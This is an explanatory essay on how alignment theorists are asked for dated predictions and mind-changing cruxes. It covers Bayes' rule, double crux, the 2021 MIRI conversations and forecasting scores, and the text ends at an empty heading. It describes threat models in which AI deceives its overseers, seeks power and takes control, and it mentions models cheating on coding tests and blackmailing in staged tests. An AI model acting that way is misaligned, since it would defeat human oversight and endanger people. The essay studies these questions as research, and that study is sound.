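# Eliciting advance predictions and mind-changing experiments from alignment theorists

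## Why alignment theorists are asked for predictions in advance

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of its theory concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that would far surpass humans in every capacity, and no such system exists. The theory's main claim is about what happens the first time an AI system becomes strong enough to take control from humans. Nobody can observe that event beforehand, and if the system does take control, there may be nobody left to revise the theory.

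Theorists who share most of the background disagree enormously about how that event will go. Because they cannot wait for the answer, some of them have asked one another for commitments in the meantime. They bet, they publish recorded predictions (dated forecasts of a result, made before the forecaster has seen it), they design studies together with opponents, and they state which observations would change their minds. A fairly small group of people has done much of this, or has declined to:

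- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
- Nate Soares is MIRI's president and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.
- Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, asked for advance predictions in the long conversations that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in 2021.
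- Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings and founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research.
- Alex Turner proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power, and has since criticized several of the classic arguments for AI risk.
- John Wentworth works independently on a theory of how minds form abstractions.
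- Ryan Greenblatt studies deceptive behavior in language models at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit.
- Matthew Barnett, once a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, co-founded the company Mechanize and is a persistent critic of MIRI.

### The missing test

MIRI's 2025 introduction, *The Problem*, divides the alignment of superintelligence into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because developers adjust a neural network until its behavior scores well but have no way to confirm which goal the training produced. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively.

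Most engineers get to learn from failures of this kind, but Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a failure at the first truly dangerous attempt kills everyone. His later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), illustrates the problem with the Mars Observer. NASA launched this $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess afterward was that fuel and oxidizer vapor had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky expects the gap between test and use to be far wider for superintelligence, partly because a capable system can work out whether it is in a position to win, which makes its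 behavior in low-stakes tests a poor guide to its behavior when the stakes are high.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp line between before and after. They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which is too strong for anyone simply to switch off and too weak to conquer the world, and they think developers will find and fix faults while AI systems are in a similar position. Christiano also expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error before the critical attempt. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, one commenter concluded that the disagreement must be about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Yudkowsky's defenders there similarly said that the question is whether people will learn enough, and that nobody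 claims they will learn nothing.

Advance predictions are worth asking for because people who disagree about how much carries over from earlier models to the critical attempt may also expect different things from the next few generations of models. But two theories can make the same predictions about everything up to the critical attempt, and then no earlier experiment will distinguish them.

Governments face a similar difficulty, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. Tests before release do not remove the dilemma, because they often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world.

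### What a threat model claims

Alignment theorists usually present their case as a threat model. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah defines a threat model as a development model (how people arrive at powerful AI) combined with a risk model (how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe). A threat model is a scenario under the classification in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), where a scenario is a conditional prediction that certain outcomes follow if certain conditions hold.

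*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a November 2022 review by DeepMind's safety team, sorts published threat models by cause and by path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which the training feedback rewards the wrong outputs. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new situations competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Five of the models, including ones by Christiano and Ngo, involve both causes and a power-seeking system that brings about catastrophe.

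The team's consensus model has the same structure. In it, developers scale up existing methods and train the result on human ratings. The resulting system plans toward an unintended goal, seeks power, and deceives its overseers, so they do not catch it. Society responds inadequately to the warning signs. Several of these steps come before any catastrophe, and researchers can look for them. But the team arrived at the model by assuming that a catastrophe had happened and asking for its most likely cause. Two people can therefore agree on every step and still differ by a factor of ten on how likely any of it is to happen.

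A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the authors do not settle and perhaps cannot: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Only the last can be fully observed in time to be useful.

### Why the date of a prediction matters

The record of AI predictions gives little reason to defer to experts when there is no decisive test. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of all the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts tend to judge well where they get quick feedback, and these forecasters got almost none. Language models have since provided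 much feedback about near-term AI, but still none about superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues count a good record of past predictions and a willingness to make clear, falsifiable ones among the few objective signs of a reliable expert.

A record of predictions is useful only if people wrote them down at the time. Once people know an outcome, they tend to believe it was almost inevitable and to misremember their own forecasts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues, who cite a 1975 study of this hindsight bias by Baruch Fischhoff, advise judging forecasters by their original words and ignoring later clarifications. The problem is acute in alignment because much of the classic theory predates language models, so readers have to decide years later what an old essay implied about a chatbot.

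A theory that can be made to fit any finding causes trouble even for people with perfect memories. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who attended a single trial heard only one of these arguments, which may have sounded reasonable. An accuser who had to write down beforehand what each finding would mean could not have used both arguments.

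Selective reporting can create the same false impression even if the theorist never bends the theory. Suppose a theorist has twenty independent expectations, each with a one-in-twenty chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is about 64 percent, and the theorist can later write an essay that mentions only the ones that did. Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses and planned analyses, with a date, before seeing the data, so readers can also see the ones that failed.

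Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself that a prediction came before the result. One objection is that, logically, evidence bears on a theory in the same way whenever it arrives. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) recounts how this objection shifted attention from when a fact became known to how the theorist built the theory. A theorist "accommodates" a fact by using it to build the theory, and predicts it otherwise. On this view, dating a prediction is mainly an easy way to show that the theorist didn't use the result, since nobody can build a theory around a result that does not exist yet.

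There is also a case for theorizing after seeing the data. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025), an economics paper, describes a trade-off between prediction contests, which weed out bad theorists, and learning from data, which improves the theories. It argues that the contests may no longer add much when datasets are large and theories are mature. This argument has less force in alignment, where theory is immature and there are no superintelligences to collect data from. It does apply to theories about current models, where data are plentiful and theorizing without looking at them first would waste them. Even then, the argument assumes that someone eventually tests the theory on new data.

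### Bayes' rule, bits and expected evidence

Bayes' rule states exactly how far a result should move someone. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, and their odds are that credence divided by their credence in the alternative. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. One in five patients is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test is positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of sickness to 3:4, and the probability from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

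Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. One bit of evidence is an observation with a likelihood ratio of two, so the positive test carries about 1.6 bits. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics encyclopedia, applies this to extraordinary claims. Someone who starts at −30 bits, odds of about one to a billion, and gets 5 bits in favor is still at −25, or about one to 33 million.

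A likelihood ratio compares how probable an outcome is under two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and a successful prediction that the competitors also made undermines none of them. If a theorist forecasts that the next model will cheat on coding tests, and the critics expected that too, the cheating should not change anyone's mind. It is therefore necessary to ask both sides for predictions, and to do so before the outcome is known, because few people will admit afterward that they had given it only a 10 percent chance.

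The same arithmetic limits what anyone can expect to learn. Before the medical test, the chance of a positive result is 42 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). A negative result, with a chance of 58 percent, would lower the probability of sickness to about 3.4 percent. The average of the two possible credences, 43 and 3.4 percent, weighted by the chance of each, is 20 percent, which is where the doctor started. In general:

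P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's credence in a hypothesis today equals the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence, and it is a case of the law of total expectation. If someone is nearly sure of a theory, a successful prediction can raise their credence only slightly, while a failed one must lower it a great deal.

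This applies to both sides of the alignment debate. A person who counts a model's blackmail in a staged test as evidence of dangerous goals must agree that good behavior in that test would have counted against such goals, at least slightly. Likewise, a person who takes friendly chatbots as a sign that alignment is easy must count unfriendly ones as evidence against that view. Someone can coherently hold that nothing about weak systems is evidence about strong ones, but then they can't cite either today's failures or today's successes as support.

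### Falsifiability and auxiliary assumptions

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called this property falsifiability, and Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory lacks it. Popper's test is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which an observation that a theory made improbable counts against the theory without refuting it.

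Armstrong and colleagues try to extract falsifiable predictions even from arguments that seem to contain none. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that AI is impossible. From the intuition behind his argument, they derive the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Sometimes they find that an argument rules out very little. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance, but his result still allows for a machine that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

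Even a precise prediction rarely follows from a theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, pointed out that theorists also need auxiliary assumptions, which they can blame instead of the theory when a prediction fails. When Uranus departed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they blamed the assumption that no undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its calculated path, they looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

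Alignment theories rely heavily on such premises. MIRI holds that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear in weaker systems. If a model passes a test for hidden goals, a theorist can keep the theory and conclude that the model was too weak to have such goals, or that it recognized the test. Either explanation may be correct, but both are available after every failed prediction.

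Suppose a theory and its auxiliary assumption together give some misbehavior a probability of 90 percent, while the rival theory gives it 30 percent, as does the first theory without the assumption. If a theorist is certain of the assumption, observing the misbehavior favors the theory by a likelihood ratio of 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the theorist gives the assumption a credence of only 20 percent, the probability of misbehavior under the theory is 42 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.4, or about half a bit. The result is then only weak evidence for the theory if the model misbehaves, and only weak evidence against it if the model behaves well. Recording the credence in advance prevents the theorist from claiming the full 1.6 bits after a success but blaming a doubtful assumption after a failure.

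Armstrong and colleagues consider finding the assumptions behind an argument more an art than a science. They recommend looking for them because experts with broad arguments tend to talk past each other until someone identifies the premise on which they differ. In Lucas's case, they concluded that this premise was that a real computer program would resemble a perfect reasoner that instantly knows everything its axioms imply.

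## Double crux and moderated debates

Armstrong and colleagues looked for hidden premises by reading what experts had published. In double crux, the people who disagree look for these premises themselves, since each of them knows their own reasons best. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method. CFAR's curriculum director, Duncan Sabien, described it publicly in 2017.

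A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the matter in dispute. A double crux is a crux for both parties that they disagree about. Suppose Alice wants schools to require uniforms because she thinks uniforms prevent bullying, and Bob opposes them because he thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong, they can stop arguing about the requirement and look for data on whether uniforms prevent bullying. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the center's later handbook, Sabien considers the exercise a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

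### The procedure

Double crux requires a good deal from its users before they start. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, an essay by Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, repeats four preconditions from Sabien's original account: each person accepts that they may be the one who is wrong, trusts that the other came to their view honestly, believes that the question has a true answer, and wants to know it. Raemon adds a long list of skills, such as noticing when one has started arguing to win and letting the other person change their mind without losing face.

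The handbook then gives five steps:

1. The two people find a disagreement. A difference of degree is enough, as when one of them gives a claim 60 percent and the other 90.
2. They operationalize it, which means replacing vague wording with something they could check. They define terms and pick specific cases. Instead of asking whether someone should be more outgoing, they ask whether that person should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
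3. They look for double cruxes. Each person writes down what would change their own mind, and they compare lists. They can also search aloud, with statements like "it would take A, B or C to make me stop believing this".
4. They "resonate", which means that each imagines the crux settled one way and then the other, and notices any reluctance to draw the agreed conclusion.
5. They repeat the search on the crux itself, until they reach a fact they can look up or an experiment they can run.

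Some disputes disappear at step 2. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, who found that colleagues had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report while meaning anything from 20 to 80 percent. Step 3 should save the most time, because participants tell each other which reasons matter to them. People who argue to win hide the reason that matters to them, perhaps in a list of eleven others, and their opponents waste effort refuting the rest.

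The last step can fail too. Two people may check the agreed claim and find that one of them still holds the original view. In that case, the claim was never that person's crux, and both have to go back to step 3.

### A dispute about handing alignment to AI

The first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, on September 5, 2021, shows how much progress the double crux steps can make on a disagreement about alignment. The two were not following the handbook, but they used its vocabulary, and their exchange fits the order of its steps fairly well.

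Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard alignment would be. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky thought that the first developers of human-level AI would have between three months and two years before others could build a system that destroys the world. In that time, someone would have to prevent this through what he calls a pivotal act. Ngo made the dispute more specific by proposing such an act: have an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would involve writing AI code and modeling human psychology in detail, so the AI would already need to be extremely well aligned before anyone could trust it with the job. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him.

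Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether it would be a crux for him if AI could understand the world much better than humans do while being much less "agentic", by which Ngo roughly meant having large-scale goals and pursuing them over long periods. Yudkowsky said that the right evidence for this would teach him something very new about intelligence. Ngo then gave a concrete case, an AI that proves theorems far beyond human level and has no goals in the outside world, and Yudkowsky said that his model of intelligence allowed for it. He would have changed his research plans if he had known a way to save the world with only machine-checked proofs, but he knew of none. Such a theorem prover would therefore have supported Ngo's optimism but barely changed Yudkowsky's pessimism.

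During a break Soares, who was moderating, suggested that a shared crux was whether a system capable of a pivotal act would by default use its outputs to steer the future. If it would, people could not safely hand alignment research to it, and if not, perhaps they could. Ngo accepted this for alignment research but not for all pivotal acts, or even necessarily most of them. He later mentioned two other possible pivotal acts: AI might help governments monitor AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together, or it might produce demonstrations of danger alarming enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky considered the necessary monitoring politically impossible, and he thought superhuman persuasion was about the worst ability one could try to align. Ngo felt he had little to add on geopolitics, so they stopped discussing it, with only partial agreement on Soares's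 suggestion.

They did keep looking for a deeper crux. Yudkowsky held that hard problems have so much in common that skill at one brings skill at others, just as nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without making it nearly able to drive blue ones. Ngo thought training could keep abilities separate, so that an AI that had only ever run experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. They came close to a measurable disagreement when Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words), could handle about 4,000. That tenfold increase surprised neither of them. A hundredfold increase would have surprised Ngo "a little", but not Yudkowsky. If that means Yudkowsky would have given it, say, a 60 percent chance and Ngo 40 percent, seeing it would provide about 0.6 bits of evidence, and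 only about attention span.

Yudkowsky named a more important candidate in their second conversation. If designing nanomachines took the same kind of thinking as predicting the shapes of proteins, which he did not believe, people might safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program. The direct test would be to build an AI that designs nanomachines, but the two were arguing about whether anyone can safely build one.

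Step 4, in which each person tries on the other's view, also caused trouble. Yudkowsky said several times that he could not convey his central intuition by talking, that people would need "homework exercises" to acquire it, and that he had not worked out which ones. Ngo offered to stop objecting for a while and just learn, but he could still only describe the intuition, not inspect it.

### Does a typical belief have a crux?

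Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that such difficulties are normal. He wrote that on most questions where reasonable people disagree, a careful person's credence depends on many considerations of moderate weight, so refuting any one of them changes it only a little. His examples included the existence of God, the top rate of income tax and whether MIRI does good work. Double cruxes must be rarer still. If one belief in five had a single crux, independently for each person, both people would have one in only one dispute in 25, and their cruxes might still differ.

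A question can also be a crux for only one side. Lewis had bet money against Carl Shulman, another researcher, on the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected that losing would substantially change his own opinion of MIRI, but he saw no reason why losing should change Shulman's, since Shulman might have other grounds for a favorable view.

Lewis also derived a consistency test from the strict definition. If C is a crux for B, then B is false whenever C is false. B can therefore be true only when C is, and so:

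P(C) ≥ P(B)

A person's confidence in a belief should not exceed their confidence in its crux. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, and whose crux is that it would cause a recession, contradicts themselves if they give the recession only a 60 percent chance. The crux then has a 40 percent chance of being false, so the tax rise should have at least a 40 percent chance of being fine. Lewis predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by trained people would break this rule, and he offered five-to-one odds on it. He thought these people had found a strong reason and called it a crux. The rule is especially demanding for confident theorists, because anyone who gives an AI catastrophe a 90 percent chance must give at least 90 percent to every claim that the catastrophe requires.

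Lewis recommended replacing double crux with what he had seen good philosophers do. Each side offers its strongest considerations. They rank these by how much each would change someone's credence, discuss them in that order, and move on when the next one looks more promising. They don't have to find a single point that would settle the disagreement. He added that finding one should worry people, because they may have given one argument too much weight.

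The center's staff made several replies. Sabien doubted that most people usually weigh many pieces of evidence carefully, and said that workshop participants were often surprised to find that cruxes existed. He also defended the search for cruxes as a teaching device. In his experience, telling people to be curious and cooperative had little effect, but asking them to look for cruxes made them behave that way. Lewis agreed that this indirect approach might work better, just as meditation might relax people more than trying to relax, but he found the evidence that double crux works unpersuasive.

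An instructor who had spent a year developing the method gave a better answer to the argument from many reasons. A person has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them are irrelevant if that person turns out to be standing on the moon. Likewise, two people may agree on all the evidence but disagree about one background assumption that determines which evidence matters. The instructor had seen this in an argument about open borders. One person believed that opening them would barely change immigration, and the two settled that point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

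Ngo and Yudkowsky's dispute has some of this structure. Both accepted that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could reason somewhat but hardly pursued goals. Ngo took this as evidence about future AI. Yudkowsky considered it much weaker evidence, because he thought GPT-3 ran on memorized shallow patterns and suspected that the systems to worry about would be built differently. The moon argument suggests that a crux exists here, but the parties could not look up the answer as they could in the open-borders case.

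### Evidence that the method works

The same instructor had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between the center's own staff, who knew the method very well. He was not convinced it was the best framework, and he more often used a one-sided version in which he tried to understand the other person's intuition without asking them to follow any procedure. He thought the most valuable thing people got from the class was the word "crux".

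Besides such testimony, there is one small set of numbers, from the center's workshops. The center paired participants, gave them about 20 minutes and had them fill in a form. Of 124 people, 49 percent reported finding a double crux. Participants rated the conversation's value at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with 8.1 among those who reported a double crux and 7.6 among those who did not. This difference is small, and a pleasant conversation may have made people readier to say that they had found one. The center did not report a comparison group that simply talked for 20 minutes, and the form had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind.

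Lewis compared this with the testimonials that alternative medicine collects from satisfied, paying customers. He offered three-to-one odds that the center would publish no peer-reviewed research within two years, and four-to-one odds that any study it did publish would show no significant benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance. A defender of the center objected that journal publication takes about 300 hours of useless bureaucracy, and proposed that a trusted outsider such as Christiano or Karnofsky judge the quality of the data instead. Sabien says in the handbook that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

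People who tried double crux outside the workshops had mixed results. *Musings on Double Crux* reports that it had hardly spread beyond the center's circles, and that groups who met to practice it often found nothing to disagree about. One commenter there twice tried to settle a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both parties were utilitarians. Others asked for a public example and received a summary of a single conversation. Two people who had watched that conversation found it instructive, but one noticed that the participants could have changed each other's minds without addressing anything the audience cared about. Another commenter pointed out that a public change of mind gives hostile readers something to quote.

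A reader of the handbook described debating something close to whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, with several others who also knew no medicine. They looked for a crux in one another's beliefs when they should have consulted a surgery textbook. Alignment theorists can't consult a textbook on superintelligence, because none has been written.

### The 2021 MIRI conversations

Raemon had complained that people he respected, such as Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, left their disagreements unresolved for years and eventually stopped discussing them. In the autumn of 2021, MIRI made a serious attempt to do better by opening private chat channels for Yudkowsky and a series of critics and colleagues, including Ngo, Christiano, Shah, Karnofsky, Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Bensinger later published the logs in chronological order in *2021 MIRI Conversations*,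 and MIRI deliberately left them raw.

The early sessions ran in blocks of about 90 minutes, with spectators reading along. Soares spoke rarely. He kept time, raised objections he expected listeners to have, suggested where to resume, and asked one side to paraphrase the other when he suspected a misunderstanding. After each of the first two sessions, Ngo wrote a summary of both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected it line by line.

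The corrections show how much two people can misread each other even in a careful conversation. Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that he was describing the current course, not making an unconditional prediction, and they needed two rounds of edits to agree on the wording. Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo kept presenting whatever he had last said as his key idea. He had talked at length about consequentialism (roughly, the search for actions that bring about a chosen outcome) because people kept disputing it, but he regarded it as fairly obvious background. Anyone listing his cruxes from the log would probably have put consequentialism first.

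Yudkowsky later also found a fault in the format. He had come with points to make while Ngo came with questions, so Yudkowsky often seemed to be dodging. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions.

Soares's notes of September 12 contain the most developed attempt at a shared crux. He compared an effective plan to a laser. The plan's many parts all push in one direction, and it corrects for obstacles. He wrote that today's AI memorizes huge numbers of shallow patterns and does not plan this way. He expected a shift to laser-like planning before AI could either save or destroy the world, and he spent almost none of his effort on aligning the shallow kind. He then drafted an opposing statement for Ngo, in which aligning shallow systems would mostly be enough and nobody could predict such a shift. Soares doubted that Ngo would endorse the exact wording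 and asked him for corrections. This crux is better than most candidates because it ties each view to a decision about what to work on, but it gives no date for the shift and no measurement that would detect it.

After two sessions, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, though he did not say that he shared them. In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far Christiano's arguments had shifted him toward expecting substantial AI progress before AI begins to improve itself. Yudkowsky did not remember the arguments shifting him at all, though he had changed his mind a good deal in response to events such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and the rise of deep learning in general.

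By MIRI's account, the series ran until late November, when Christiano and Yudkowsky ended their part by discussing near-term predictions, some of which led to a bet on the mathematics olympiad. An open discussion on LessWrong followed, titled *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*. One participant there attributed their remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky partly to a moderate difference in how the two of them thought about the future, but more to a large difference in how they communicated. If that is right, it made sense to spend time on paraphrases and summaries, but several months of them were not enough.

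### Timelines in 2023 and common ground in 2025

The next attempt was easier to follow because it addressed a narrower question. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published on LessWrong in 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of Epoch discussed when transformative AI would arrive. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median estimates of how long it would take before AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

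Oliver Habryka, who moderated, set aside a few hours to look for the most likely cruxes. He began with two well-defined questions so that the participants wouldn't disagree merely about words. At the end, Kokotajlo proposed concrete milestones, and they put numbers on how far each one would move their timelines. This gave them several partial cruxes instead of a single one. That answers much of Lewis's objection, since a milestone can move a forecast by three years without overturning it. Habryka regretted that they had too little time to go into depth.

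A later review in *AI Timelines* gives some idea of whose forecasts changed. The reviewer's own forecast had been slightly earlier than Cotra's in 2023 and had since moved about halfway toward Kokotajlo's, measured by the geometric mean. On the medians above, that halfway point is about seven years. The review found Kokotajlo's picture of 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but actual progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. The reviewer also believed, guessing from outside, that Cotra's timelines had become somewhat shorter and Kokotajlo's somewhat longer. These changes came after a year or more of new AI systems, so they are weak evidence of the conversation's effect.

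Kokotajlo and others have since run similar exercises several times, and participants found them valuable. But the reviewer in *AI Timelines* was unsure how much anyone had changed their mind. Another reviewer agreed that the discussion was still a good guide to the unsettled cruxes.

In 2025, members of two opposing groups published a joint text on their common ground. Kokotajlo had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. They agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such a system will arrive soon, which later events will settle.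 But the text mainly collects views that the two groups found they already shared, so it is poor evidence on whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

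## How to calculate what a crux is worth

Partial cruxes, like the milestones in Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil's dialogue, differ in size, so anyone who has time to investigate only a few needs a way to compare them.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has two scores for what a crux is worth. Value of information is how much someone should expect the answer to a question to change their own credence. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce, on average, the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used both scores in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to rank candidate cruxes between AI-risk skeptics and people worried about AI. The scores require only probabilities that people can state today, so anyone can calculate them years before the answer is known.

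### The probabilities behind the scores

Let U be the outcome in dispute, here a catastrophe caused by AI, and let C be some nearer event, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers without permission by 2030. Each person states P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). Conservation of expected evidence then fixes the fourth number:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / P(not C)

Suppose two invented people, A and B, each estimate three probabilities. A gives catastrophe 20 percent, the event 30 percent, and catastrophe 35 percent if the event happens. A therefore gives a 10.5 percent chance that both happen (0.3 × 35). The other 9.5 of A's 20 percentage points must come from the 70 percent of cases without the event, so catastrophe is 13.6 percent likely in those cases. B gives 0.1, 10 and 0.5 percent for the same three probabilities, which implies a 0.056 percent chance of catastrophe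 if the event does not happen.

| | A's credence in catastrophe | B's credence in catastrophe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| The event happens | 35% | 0.5% | 34.5 |
| It does not happen | 13.6% | 0.056% | 13.5 |

FRI's software package, *voivod*, has one function for people who stated three numbers and another for people who stated all four. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for three and calculated the fourth.

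People often give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a related FRI project that interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI risk. Forecasters in the project often began with answers in which P(C) × P(U | C) was larger than P(U), which made a catastrophe following the event more likely than a catastrophe of any kind. The survey detected this and prompted them to revise. The same rule limits how far anyone can plan to raise their forecast if the event happens, because P(U | C) cannot exceed P(U) / P(C). B starts at 0.1 percent and gives the event a 10 percent chance, so B cannot coherently plan to go above 1 percent if it happens.

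A conditional forecast is also ambiguous. Suppose C is the passage of a strict AI law. The law might itself reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become frightening enough to make legislators act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants treated the event as evidence and took into account everything it would reveal. The scores require this reading, so a high score does not show that C would cause or prevent anything.

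### Value of information

FRI measures learning with the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If someone's credence moves from p to q, and q is the right credence to hold, the move improves their expected score by an amount that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

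Value of information (VOI) is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, which FRI's published examples use, A would gain 0.0264 if the event happened and 0.0062 if it did not. Weighting these gains by 30 and 70 percent gives A a VOI of 0.0122. B's VOI is 0.00022, about 55 times smaller.

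This comparison is unfair to B, who is already nearly certain and has little left to learn. FRI therefore also divides each score by the highest one that person could get, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

The maximum is 0.217 for A and 0.0034 for B, so the question provides 5.6 percent of A's maximum and 6.5 percent of B's. By this measure, the question is slightly more informative for B, although B would move by less than half a point.

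Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. The raw score still gives the second change about nine times the weight of the first, though squaring the changes would make that factor 900. Only the percentage of the maximum ranks the first change higher.

That percentage has its own weakness. For people with tiny credences, an event they hardly expect can make it large. One of eight superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) in McCaslin and colleagues' survey gave a 0.5 percent chance to a scenario in which AI systems lock many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing. If it happened, this forecaster would have raised their credence in human extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. The question therefore reached 25 percent of this person's maximum. Its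 average across all eight forecasters was 3.6 percent, the highest of any question due by 2030, but the other seven averaged only about half a percent.

Even so, VOI is a stricter standard than people usually apply when they talk about cruxes, since they often name whatever would shock them most. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would greatly increase someone's worry, however unlikely it is. In *Conditional Trees*, interviewers asked experts for events with at least a 10 percent chance, but the experts still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier ones.

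When used to choose a question, VOI ignores when the answer will arrive, so a question about 2070 can score higher than one about 2030. It also ignores how much money and effort it would take to find out, and whether anyone would act differently afterward. Economists use the same name for a different quantity, the expected gain from making a better decision. VOI also depends on the person's own P(C), so someone who is wrongly sure that an event won't happen will give it a low VOI and may be badly surprised.

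### Value of discrimination

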